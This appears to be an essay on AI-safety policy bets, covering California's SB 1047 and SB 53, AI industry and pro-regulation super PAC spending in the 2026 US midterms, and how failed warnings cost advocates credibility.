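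How far the reply applies to a person depends on how much power they have. If a single donor to the SB 1047 campaign had not donated, probably nothing would have changed, so her position was closer to the investor's than to Newsom's. She also had no mandate from voters, who choose governors partly to take such risks on their behalf and can remove them afterwards, but cannot vote out a donor, a campaign group or an AI company.

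### Did the backers of SB 1047 lose?

Bettors can usually tell whether they won, but this is harder for the people who backed SB 1047, even though the bill's history is short and well documented.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier AI models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It would have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms". Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic pressed for changes to limit developers' legal obligations and won amendments clarifying that a company would not be punished unless its model harmed the public.

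The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025.

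Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* sets out how much narrower it is:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Put safeguards in place before training a model | Publish safety plans and a report on each new model |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Required | Not required |
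| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model with $200 million of computing costs, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $20 million to $1 million. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of independent safety assessments, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

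Economic Security California Action (2025), which sponsored both Wiener bills, titled its press release on SB 53 "Victory!" and described the law as the end of a campaign of several years. Critics told the San Francisco Public Press that the weakened provisions left loopholes in the state's power to police AI.

Whether the backers of SB 1047 lost their bet depends on which goal they are judged by. If the goal was to make SB 1047 law, they lost in 2024. If it was to get a binding California law on frontier AI within two years, they won in 2025. If it was compulsory audits, they have not won so far. Writing down one of these goals at the start would have made it clear whether they got the law they wanted, but not whether that law makes anyone safer.

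Aaronson's nuclear example has the same difficulty over a longer period. He says the activists' certainty was as misplaced as it could be, but adds that they would have saved civilisation after all if global warming turned out to be the only thing preventing another ice age.

### How far markets and polls can supply a price

A shareholder doesn't need her bet to be settled because she can check the share price every day. SB 1047 also had something like a price, since prediction markets put its chance of becoming law at 33% the day before the veto. Supporters later used that figure to estimate how much investors thought the bill would cost the industry.

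Four large companies tied to AI, including Nvidia, rose by about 0.5% on average after the veto, about as much as the Nasdaq index that day, so investors apparently did not expect the bill to do these companies serious damage. If investors had expected it to cut Nvidia's value by 6%, a one-in-three chance of its passing should already have lowered the share price by about 2%, and the price should have recovered that loss after the veto.

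That is useful evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would have crippled the industry, though one day's prices are noisy and are weak evidence of the effects on small start-ups or people who release free models. Prices also don't measure the bill's benefits, such as a lower risk of a biological attack, because those would not have raised any company's share price.

Opinion polls are another substitute, but campaigners can skew them. Opponents of SB 1047 published a poll with wording that supporters considered badly slanted. When people from both sides agreed on a poll's wording, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. So politicians could learn roughly what the bill would cost large companies and how voters felt about it, but not how much it would improve safety.

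### Did the bill prepare the ground or provoke a backlash?

Supporters of SB 1047 can argue that the bill influenced later policy debates despite being vetoed. Wiener said on the day of the veto that the debate had dramatically advanced AI safety internationally. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had expected consumer-protection bills to dominate AI legislation in 2025. Those bills made little progress, while AI safety legislation, the previous year's biggest defeat, "made a spectacular comeback". The firm counted about a dozen AI safety bills in nine states, a small share of the 1,102 AI bills it was tracking.

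SB 1047 influenced the later bills fairly directly. Newsom set up his expert group because of the veto, and SB 53 follows the group's report. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that later bills in California, New York and Michigan focused on transparency partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. SB 1047 also inspired New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes.

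John Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, instead credits the veto, writing that it could clear the way for more pragmatic policies. Much of what happened next fits his account equally well. SB 53 needed both a bold bill to start the argument and a governor to reject it, and no one can test what would have happened with only one of them. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, the writer Dean Ball feared a worse outcome, saying some supporters seemed to be threatening a "revenge arc". In California, at least, Wiener came back with a milder bill.

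The opposite reading is that SB 1047 mobilized an industry that had been paying little attention. Mainstream academics and companies had little reason to lobby legislators before the bill appeared, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in the spring of 2024, and Pluribus News described the opposition to the bill as a new chapter in the tech industry's lobbying there. The super PAC Leading the Future followed a year later, and one of its stated goals was to counter "doomer" voices, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

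Timing alone does not show that SB 1047 caused any of this. AI companies were growing fast and would have wanted lobbyists sooner or later. KQED also describes a California bill on discrimination by AI systems that failed the same year. Nearly 100 companies opposed it, including a health insurer and a dating app, although it had nothing to do with catastrophes. The super PAC was also encouraged by the cryptocurrency campaign it was copying, according to Gizmodo, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

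Better evidence could separate the two readings. Company records would point to a backlash if they showed that lobbying budgets jumped after February 2024 and that the new money went mostly to fighting bills on catastrophic risk. If the companies fought bills on discrimination or children's safety just as hard, SB 1047 probably wasn't the trigger. To test whether SB 1047 helped bring about later bills, researchers could ask the sponsors whether they would have written those bills anyway, and whether legislators would have passed a transparency law in 2024 without a fight over a stronger bill.

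For now, the evidence that SB 1047 shaped later laws is stronger than the evidence that it caused a backlash, because the first consists of documents and named decisions and the second rests mostly on timing. The bill may well have done both. If so, a backer would have to weigh the benefit of a weaker law that was enacted against the harm of better organised opponents.

### Warnings that change the outcome

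MacAskill and Moll cannot make the US economy grow by betting on it. But people who issue a public warning are trying to change what happens, which makes the warning hard to judge afterwards.

The more a warning reduces a risk, the more likely the speaker is to seem to have exaggerated it. If an AI disaster has a 20% chance of happening when nobody acts, and a warning leads a government to take precautions that cut the chance to 5%, the warning was well worth heeding. Yet 95 times in 100 no disaster follows, and the speaker appears to have been wrong. In 80 of those 95 cases there would have been no disaster anyway, and in the other 15 the warning prevented it, but the public can't tell which cases are which.

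The year-2000 computer bug is the usual example. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little failed when the date came. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been a hoax.

The value of preparing for the year 2000 bug could be judged by comparing countries, because some had prepared much less than others. Italy and Russia did comparatively little and had few serious failures, which suggests that at least some of the money spent elsewhere was wasted. But they also depended less on computers and used software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. Faulty programs that were missed could do harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months and gave more than 150 of them the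 wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. The warning was probably right about the fault, and some organisations probably overspent on fixing it. Even that conclusion depends on comparison with countries that did little, and a worldwide AI rule would leave no such countries to compare.

A warning can also help bring about what it warns of. Critics say AI safety advocates inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by insisting that superintelligent AI was possible and would be immensely powerful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lent support to this claim in 2023 when he wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

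This is good evidence that the warnings affected who founded the laboratories, and perhaps when, but weaker evidence that AI as a whole arrived much sooner. Neural networks were already improving quickly when OpenAI opened in 2015, and Google had bought DeepMind the year before, so large companies had commercial reasons to invest. The founders' worries may also have made the laboratories more careful than those that would have been founded in their place. Nobody knows how to weigh these effects against each other.

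Forecasts of an international race carry a similar danger. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a series of essays predicting human-level AI within a few years and urging Western democracies to stay ahead of China. If American officials believe such a forecast and spend more, Chinese officials have a reason to do the same, and the race becomes real even if there was none when he wrote. Critics of safety campaigns also worry that a government convinced of AI's power will develop it for its armed forces instead of restraining it.

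Financial bets can also change the odds. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and investors who buy newly issued shares in an AI company help pay for its data centres. But people consider it cheating for a gambler to fix a match she has bet on, whereas they expect a campaigner to try to influence the result, because that is the purpose of campaigning.

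### Cases on the border

An activist short-seller borrows a company's shares, sells them, and publishes a report saying the company is overvalued. Suppose she sells 1,000 shares at $50. If the report persuades investors and the price falls to $30, she buys the shares back and gains $20,000. If the price rises to $90, she loses $40,000. She publishes the report to make her own bet more likely to succeed, and if it does, shareholders who never dealt with her lose money. But investors judge her claim every day through the share price, and her bet ends when she returns the shares.

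A company that plans to sell safety audits to AI developers makes both kinds of bet. Its investors' money is a financial bet, and its lobbying is a policy bet with a financial reward attached. SB 1047 would have required developers to buy audits, while under SB 813 the company has to persuade them to volunteer. If no compulsory law ever passes, the company may fail and its owners may lose their investment, as Ngo says. If it lobbies successfully for a bad law, its owners profit and other people bear the harm.

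The same is true of employees of AI laboratories who hold shares and also try to influence the law. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the backers of Leading the Future, which started with $100 million. Some Anthropic employees want stricter rules and hold shares in a company that has asked for them. In both cases, the share price reflects what a law does for the company and can rise while the public loses, so owners can't use it to judge whether they have made a mistake in policy.

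The British politician Philip Davies combined the two kinds of bet differently, reportedly betting £8,000 that he would lose his own seat in the 2024 election (ISRF, 2025). The bet insured him financially against losing his job, but it also gave him a reason to care less about winning. His supporters, who had put time and votes into his campaign, received nothing from the bet.

| Case | Can outsiders lose? | What has a price? | Can the bettor change the odds? |
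|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moll's wager | No | The whole bet | No |
| Activist short-seller | Yes, other shareholders | The whole bet | Yes, by persuading investors |
| Audit company that needs a law | Yes, if the law is bad | The company, but not the law's effect on safety | Yes, by lobbying |
| Laboratory employee who lobbies | Yes, the public | The shares, but not the law's effect on safety | Yes, by lobbying |
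| Backer of SB 1047 | Yes, the public | The chance of passage and the cost to large companies | Yes, by campaigning |

The lack of a market price may set policy bets apart from financial ones. In the three cases that involve a law, no market puts a value on what the law is supposed to achieve. Losses to outsiders and influence over the result don't separate the two kinds of bet, because both also occur in ordinary finance.

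### Governments as fund managers

The political scientists Bertelli and John (2012) argue in *Public Policy Investment* that politics has a working substitute for prices. They treat a government as a fund manager who invests the public's attention in a portfolio of policy areas. The space each area gets in the election manifesto sets its initial weight, and the government shifts the weights once in office. The government earns or loses "policy capital", which improves its chance of re-election. On this view, policy risks differ from financial risks only in degree, and a politician can manage them in much the same way.

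Bertelli and John tested the idea on Britain from 1971 to 2000 and found that the risk and return of a government's portfolio predicted election results. Anthony Bertelli described more of the findings in an interview, the USC Bedrosian Center's *Public Policy Investment*. Governments took more risk in office than their manifestos had promised, and there was no sign that voters generally punished them for it. But a departure from the manifesto hurt the government in by-elections during the same year before the effect faded, so it was dangerous shortly before a general election. Prime ministers gave more attention to economic, environmental and foreign policy after successes there, but they cut back on social policy and law and order after successes, apparently to protect their gains.

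Bertelli and John concede in a footnote that there is no political market in which voters continuously judge individual policies. In their account, the government treats opinion polls as price signals, and these signals are noisier for some prime ministers than for others. Their later book, which has the same name as the paper, adds that not every change in opinion counts as a signal.

Their evidence shows that politicians can spread risk and adjust as they learn, and an organisation campaigning on AI could copy them by backing several measures and moving its effort as support changes. But they measure the return as public approval. That is a reasonable measure of how a government is doing with voters, who can see whether prices are rising or hospitals are full. Voters have much less evidence to judge by when a law is meant to prevent a rare disaster. Newsom could learn from a poll that most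 Californians wanted SB 1047, but not whether its safeguards would have stopped a dangerous model, because the people polled did not know that either.

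## When opponents answer: election spending on AI in 2026

Buying $10,000 of Nvidia shares provokes no opposition, because the seller doesn't know who the buyer is and gains nothing from making her in particular lose. But a group that announces it will spend $10 million to keep a candidate out of Congress gives the candidate's allies a reason to raise money too. The candidate can also campaign on who is paying for the ads.

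Opponents can also target very large or well-known financial positions. In January 2021, small investors bought shares in the retailer GameStop, partly to hurt hedge funds that had bet on its price falling, and one of the funds lost about half its value that month. Most investors can avoid this by keeping their positions private, but super PACs have to report their spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), within a day or two when an election is near.

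### A simple contest model

Economists often describe fights like this with a formula in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending:

chance of winning = own spending / (own spending + opponents' spending)

If each side spends $1 million, each has a 50% chance. If one side adds $3 million, its chance rises to 4/5, or 80%. If the other side then adds $3 million, the first side's chance falls back to 4/8, or 50%, and both sides have spent an extra $3 million without improving their chances.

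Both sides still find it hard to hold back. Suppose winning is worth $40 million to each. If both have spent $1 million and one adds $3 million, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, a gain worth $12 million to it. The other side can make the same calculation. Spending settles at $10 million each, because beyond that point the increase in a side's chance of winning is worth less than the extra money it spends. Together they have then spent $20 million, half the value of the prize, and each still has a 50% chance of winning.

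The formula treats every dollar as equally persuasive and leaves out differences between the candidates, such as their popularity. It also assumes that ads always help the side that buys them and that both sides care only about the race in question. The 2026 US midterm elections cast doubt on all of these assumptions.

### Who paid, and what they wanted

Two networks of super PACs supplied most of the AI money. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wanted light regulation and pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Its biggest donors included OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, along with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*).

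Public First wanted stronger safeguards, and much of its backing came from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Public First appeared some months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argues that the backers of Leading the Future were themselves responding to Anthropic's support for state AI laws (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). On his account, their money then provoked Public First.

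Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. For *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online ad campaigns. One ad in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while another in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future supported both men through its two arms. The people who saw those ads were probably not moved by an argument about AI.

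### The New York 12th district primary

The biggest fight was over a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, where the primary effectively chose the next member of Congress. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law partly inspired by SB 1047. In November 2025, Leading the Future named him as a target. In *Alex Bores: Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) recalls that the group first pledged "millions" against him and, three weeks later, at least $10 million. By his account, its founders said openly that they wanted to "make an example" of him.

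Public First responded with its own spending. The table shows how the two networks' spending grew and what the contest formula would have predicted for Bores if nobody else had spent anything.

| Date | Against Bores | For Bores | Chance by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 29 | $4.0 million | $3.0 million | 43% |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | Over $10 million | At least 57% |
| Final filings | $8.2 million | $15.0 million | 65% |

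The May figures come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker of FEC filings. The June figures come from *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The final figures come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), which covers filings up to November 11.

Bores lost on June 23. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, and three other candidates took 11%, 7% and 6%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). The formula's estimate that Bores had a 65% chance of winning leaves out the $10 million spent supporting Lasher by a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Counting that as money against Bores lowers his chance to 45%. Lasher was also endorsed by the governor and the retiring congressman, and observers already expected him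 to win before any AI money arrived.

Published totals for the race differ because they count different things. Rogelberg's $19 million covers only spending for Bores, but from all the super PACs that favour AI regulation, including one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Adding the $8 million spent against Bores brings the total to $27 million. Sledge's $21.3 million covers both sides but only the two big networks. It implies that Public First spent about $13 million. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported the same figure, but the final filings show somewhat more.

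### What the money bought in New York

Leading the Future defeated Bores but got little of what it wanted. Lasher, the winner, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, the SB 1047 critic who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, since Lasher could prove worse for the industry.

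Public First's co-leader, Brad Carson, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. He thought the fight had made AI safety more prominent and said he would welcome another like it. Bores had also tried to use the attacks to his advantage, calling the spending "in its way, a credential" and arguing that it showed voters something real was at stake. Kovacevich dismissed this as spin, which he said people need only when they don't succeed.

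Part of Carson's claim concerns whether the attack ads helped Bores, their target. Nathan Calvin, by then at the pro-regulation group Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. His rise from single digits to 35% was large, but his allies spent more than $15 million on ads praising him over the same months, so nobody can tell how much of it came from the backlash.

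The evidence that voters came to care more about AI is mixed. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39. Months of news about jobs and data centres could have caused that rise even without the Manhattan primary.

### The November results

The most often quoted figure for the midterms as a whole, $250 million, comes from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). It combines cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, and White's later *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) attributes $170 million of it to cryptocurrency. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which matches Stan's figure of $79 million spread over 68 House and Senate seats. PaidForPolitics attributes $36.0 million to Leading the Future's network and $26.8 million to Public First's, and smaller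 groups such as Larsen's probably account for most of the rest. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much higher figure, over $180 million, because it counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent it.

On November 4, White counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner, and the side backed by cryptocurrency or AI money had lost nine of them. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Michigan's 4th district, still undecided that morning, then went against its cryptocurrency-backed Republican, bringing the total to ten losses in thirteen races. Most of the money lost was cryptocurrency's, since more than $64 million went into Ohio's Senate race, where the industry failed to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown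 from returning to the Senate.

AI groups spent far less in close races. These are the main ones:

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
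| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary; the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Don Davis (Democrat) |
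| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Pete Ricketts (Republican) |

South Carolina was the AI industry's largest bet on a competitive general election. Stan counts $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. White puts the AI money at nearly $4.1 million, including spending on the primary runoff, and PaidForPolitics lists $2.3 million from Leading the Future's Republican arm alone. Andrews had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

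Public First won in Colorado, where Carson had said he would welcome another fight. Larsen's super PAC had also spent $977,000 helping Rutinel through the primary.

Both networks mostly avoided such contests. Sledge found that they put $50.7 million into primaries and that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mainly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

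Spending on safe seats makes a group look much more influential than it is. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which Leading the Future took as its model, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White sorted the races by how close they were expected to be and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 in which the outcome was in doubt. The AI networks' overall rates should be read with the same caution. In decided general-election races, 69% of the money from Leading the Future's side and 77% from Public First's side backed winners, but the 77% is a share of only $1.1 million.

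### What the results cannot show

Election results alone don't show that the money failed, although even OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. A group that spends only on races that are close to even will lose about half of them, even if every ad wins votes. Wins are also weak evidence, because a group that spends only on certain winners will have a perfect record even if its ads do nothing. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, but this proves little because donors like to be on good terms with likely winners.

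The swing towards the Democrats matters even more. Democrats won six of the seven races in the table of AI races, whichever side's money was involved, and in the seventh, Ricketts in Nebraska was running against an independent. The main Republican super PAC for Senate races spent $345.1 million in decided contests, but only 3% of that money backed winners, compared with all of the $281.5 million spent by its Democratic counterpart. Neither group was campaigning over AI. Because most Republicans in close races lost that year, Graham's defeat is weak evidence about Leading the Future's strategy, and Rutinel's victory is equally weak evidence about Public First's.

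Data centres also make the results harder to interpret. On the same day, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Andrews' nickname for Graham suggests that she thought the issue could win votes, but voters who dislike a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills and have no opinion on whether developers should test their models for dangerous abilities. To isolate the effect of the money, researchers would need something like randomly chosen districts, or at least polls taken before and after the ads in otherwise similar places.

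### Does concentrated spending defeat itself?

Leicht argues that election spending tends to provoke opposition, because the more money AI safety donors put through a few closely related organisations, the easier it becomes for opponents to identify the group, raise funds against it and run ads about it. He calls this homeostasis, after the way a body returns to its normal temperature. He also thinks opponents don't need to match the spending, because once an attempt to gain influence has attracted enough attention, a fraction of the sum can stop it. In the formula, each of the opponents' dollars would then count for several of the spender's.

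The New York race supports the first part of his argument better than the second. Spending did prompt more spending on both sides. The side that spent less got the result it wanted, but Lasher had been the favourite all along, so Leading the Future's $8 million may not have changed the outcome.

A better example of a cheap reply comes from Oregon in 2022. Carrick Flynn, a researcher on AI policy and pandemic prevention, ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed later that year, spent more than $10 million supporting him, an extraordinary amount for a first-time candidate. When the House Democrats' own super PAC added about $1 million, Flynn's rivals protested together. Much of the coverage was then about why a cryptocurrency billionaire wanted this seat. The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus bought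 ads for Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who beat Flynn by about 37% to 18%.

Flynn had far more outside money than Salinas, so the contest formula would have made him the overwhelming favourite. His opponents' most effective reply was to point out where his money came from, which cost them almost nothing. But Flynn was barely known in the district when he entered, and he finished second in a field of nine. The money probably won him votes, though it also gave others a reason to vote against him.

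### The case for answering

The people who ran the campaign for Bores have a serious reply to Leicht, which he acknowledges. If nobody had answered Leading the Future, it could have claimed to end the career of anyone who wrote an AI law. Fairshake gained a similar reputation in 2024, when it took credit for Brown's defeat in Ohio and the head of Coinbase, one of its backers, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career". Such a threat costs little to maintain, because legislators who believe it give way before the group spends anything on them. Bores warned that a successful attack on him would have a chilling effect in every statehouse.

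On this argument, Public First was paying for more than one seat. Suppose an unanswered attack on Bores would have frightened ten legislators into dropping AI bills, and the reply reassured all of them. The $15 million then works out to $1.5 million per legislator, and it was well spent if each bill was worth more than that, even though Bores lost.

This argument is weakest in assuming that the reply reassures legislators. It should if they are mainly afraid of losing, since they now know that help will come. But some may be more afraid of the fight itself, and a reply makes the fight bigger. A legislator could conclude from New York that sponsoring an AI bill will bring more than $20 million of outside advertising into her next primary. Leicht thinks this is already happening. He writes that congressional leaders are encouraging members to take no position on AI because the money makes every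 race it enters about AI. Before the primary, Bores reported that Democratic candidates were getting much the same advice.

There are also signs that the reply worked. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won a seat in the state Senate. Lasher co-sponsored the same law as Bores, and Leading the Future left him alone, so his experience may be the most useful to a cautious legislator.

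## How a failed prediction costs credibility

Public First lost the Manhattan primary in June 2026 and still had money to spend in Colorado that autumn. An adviser who warns legislators of a disaster that never comes loses credibility, her power to change an audience's mind, which may be harder to replace than money. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will help someone attack the power grid. The adviser has a good deal of credibility with him if her testimony moves him to 15%, and none if he stays at 5%. The reputational cost of a policy bet is the future influence lost because an audience now trusts a speaker, or the speaker's group, less. Clark's worry about looking like Chicken Little was about this cost.

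### What people mean by crying wolf

The boy who cried wolf was lying, and once the villagers found out, they had good reason to doubt whatever he said next. People now also use "crying wolf" to describe honest mistakes and predictions that only appear mistaken. A speaker may sincerely say that AI will certainly cause a mass-casualty attack by 2027 and be wrong. Or she may say that there is a one in five chance of such an attack, and then none happens.

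The lie shows that the speaker is dishonest, and the failed forecast suggests poor judgement. The quiet year after she warned of a one-in-five chance of an attack shows very little, because her warning implied that a quiet year was four times as likely as an attack.

It can be hard to tell whether even a confident forecast has failed. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that within about six months AI would be writing 90% of code. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, says that nothing close to this happened. Amodei replied that it was true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. Whether his prediction failed depends on whose code counts. MacAskill and Moll settled this kind of question in writing before they bet.

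### What a listener should conclude

Suppose a legislator meets a new adviser and gives even odds that she is sound or an alarmist. When a sound adviser issues a warning, the event follows 20% of the time. When an alarmist does, it follows 2% of the time. The adviser warns of something, and it doesn't happen. That was 80% likely if she is sound and 98% likely if she is an alarmist, so by Bayes' rule

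chance that she is sound = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 45%

The legislator can repeat the calculation after every warning. The last column below shows the probability he should then assign to her next warning coming true.

| Record so far | Belief that she is sound | Chance that her next warning comes true |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings yet | 50% | 11% |
| One non-event | 45% | 10% |
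| Five non-events | 27% | 7% |
| Ten non-events | 12% | 4% |
| Five non-events, then one event | 78% | 16% |

Each non-event multiplies the odds that she is sound by about 0.82, and each event multiplies them by ten, so one event makes up for eleven non-events. But the legislator may stop listening before an event happens. A sound adviser has a 33% chance of seeing nothing happen after her first five warnings, so a legislator who stops listening after five non-events in a row will drop one sound adviser in three.

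An adviser loses much more credibility when a confident forecast fails than when a cautious one does. Suppose a sound adviser's forecasts come true 90% of the time and an alarmist's still only 2%. A single miss now cuts the legislator's belief that the adviser is sound from 50% to 9%. A forecast that comes true raises it to 98%, but a 20% warning that came true would already have raised it to 91%. Compared with the 20% warning, the confident forecast therefore gains the adviser seven more points if it comes true and loses her 36 more if it fails.

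The arithmetic assumes that the legislator remembers the probability she gave and would have heard if the event had happened. It also assumes that nobody acted on the warning. If officials took precautions, the fact that the event didn't happen should count against her even less.

Nobody can gain credibility from a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to recognize that it was right. Caplan had to pay Yudkowsky in advance for the same reason. A person who warns only of extinction can still lose her audience's trust as the years pass. She has to earn that trust with forecasts of earlier events, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year.

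### Should audiences punish honest warnings?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks audiences treat honest warnings absurdly. She argues that if a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth tolerating as many as 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. Yet people treat a single warning that doesn't come true as shameful, so those who see a real danger keep quiet for fear of using up everyone's credibility.

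A parable that circulated among effective altruists illustrates the same complaint. A boy warns that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find none and call him an alarmist. On the third day nobody comes when he calls, and a wolf eats the villagers. Even if the boy's 5% estimates are exactly right, there is a 36% chance that he gives twenty warnings and no wolf appears.

One reader objected that the shepherd and his neighbours have different stakes. An attack may be a hundred times worse than a false alarm for the shepherd, but only ten times worse for a neighbour who has to get out of bed. The neighbour should come only when the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. He would answer the adviser's first two warnings and ignore the third, based on the figures in the table. Someone for whom an attack is twenty times worse would stop coming after eight warnings with no attack. Someone for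 whom it is a hundred times worse would keep coming even if he knew she was an alarmist, since a 2% chance is enough for him.

This seems right, and it weakens Grace's claim that audiences are simply bad with numbers. People who expect to be harmed by AI regulation, or who think a disaster would be less bad than advocates say, can reasonably stop listening sooner. But this doesn't justify giving up after one warning and calling the speaker a fraud.

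Grace would rather people collected long records of predictions and scored them. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and averages the result over all the forecasts, so a lower score is better. If two of ten warnings come true, a speaker who put each at 20% scores 0.16, one who put each at 90% scores 0.65, and a sceptic who put each at 2% scores 0.19. A forecaster who cared only about this score would do best by stating the probability she believes.

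Scoring helps less when the record is short. If none of the ten warnings comes true, the sceptic scores 0.0004 and the 20% forecaster 0.04. Lower is better, so the sceptic looks like the better judge. Even if an eleventh warning then comes true, the sceptic stays slightly ahead, with an average score of 0.088 against 0.095. Forecasts of catastrophe are too few to score this way, unlike forecasts about AI's abilities.

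There is also an argument for sounding the alarm while a danger is small. *Should we cry "wolf"?* describes a shepherd who sees a wolf the size of a chihuahua. If the villagers ignore it, they may get used to ignoring slightly larger ones, but if they come, they get practice for the real thing. The post also acknowledges that villagers who hear "wolf" and find a chihuahua may decide that the shepherd was lying. One reader suggested shouting something more accurate, such as "let's prepare for real wolf".

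### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company heads signed a statement saying the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. That summer Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who shares the concern, worried that the campaign had succeeded too early. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. In that case, he wrote, people would look back in 2028 and find the fuss of 2023 a bit silly, just as the real danger was approaching. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed and hard to persuade again. He advised advocates to say openly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and not to quarrel with researchers working on AI's present harms, who might well appear to have been right.

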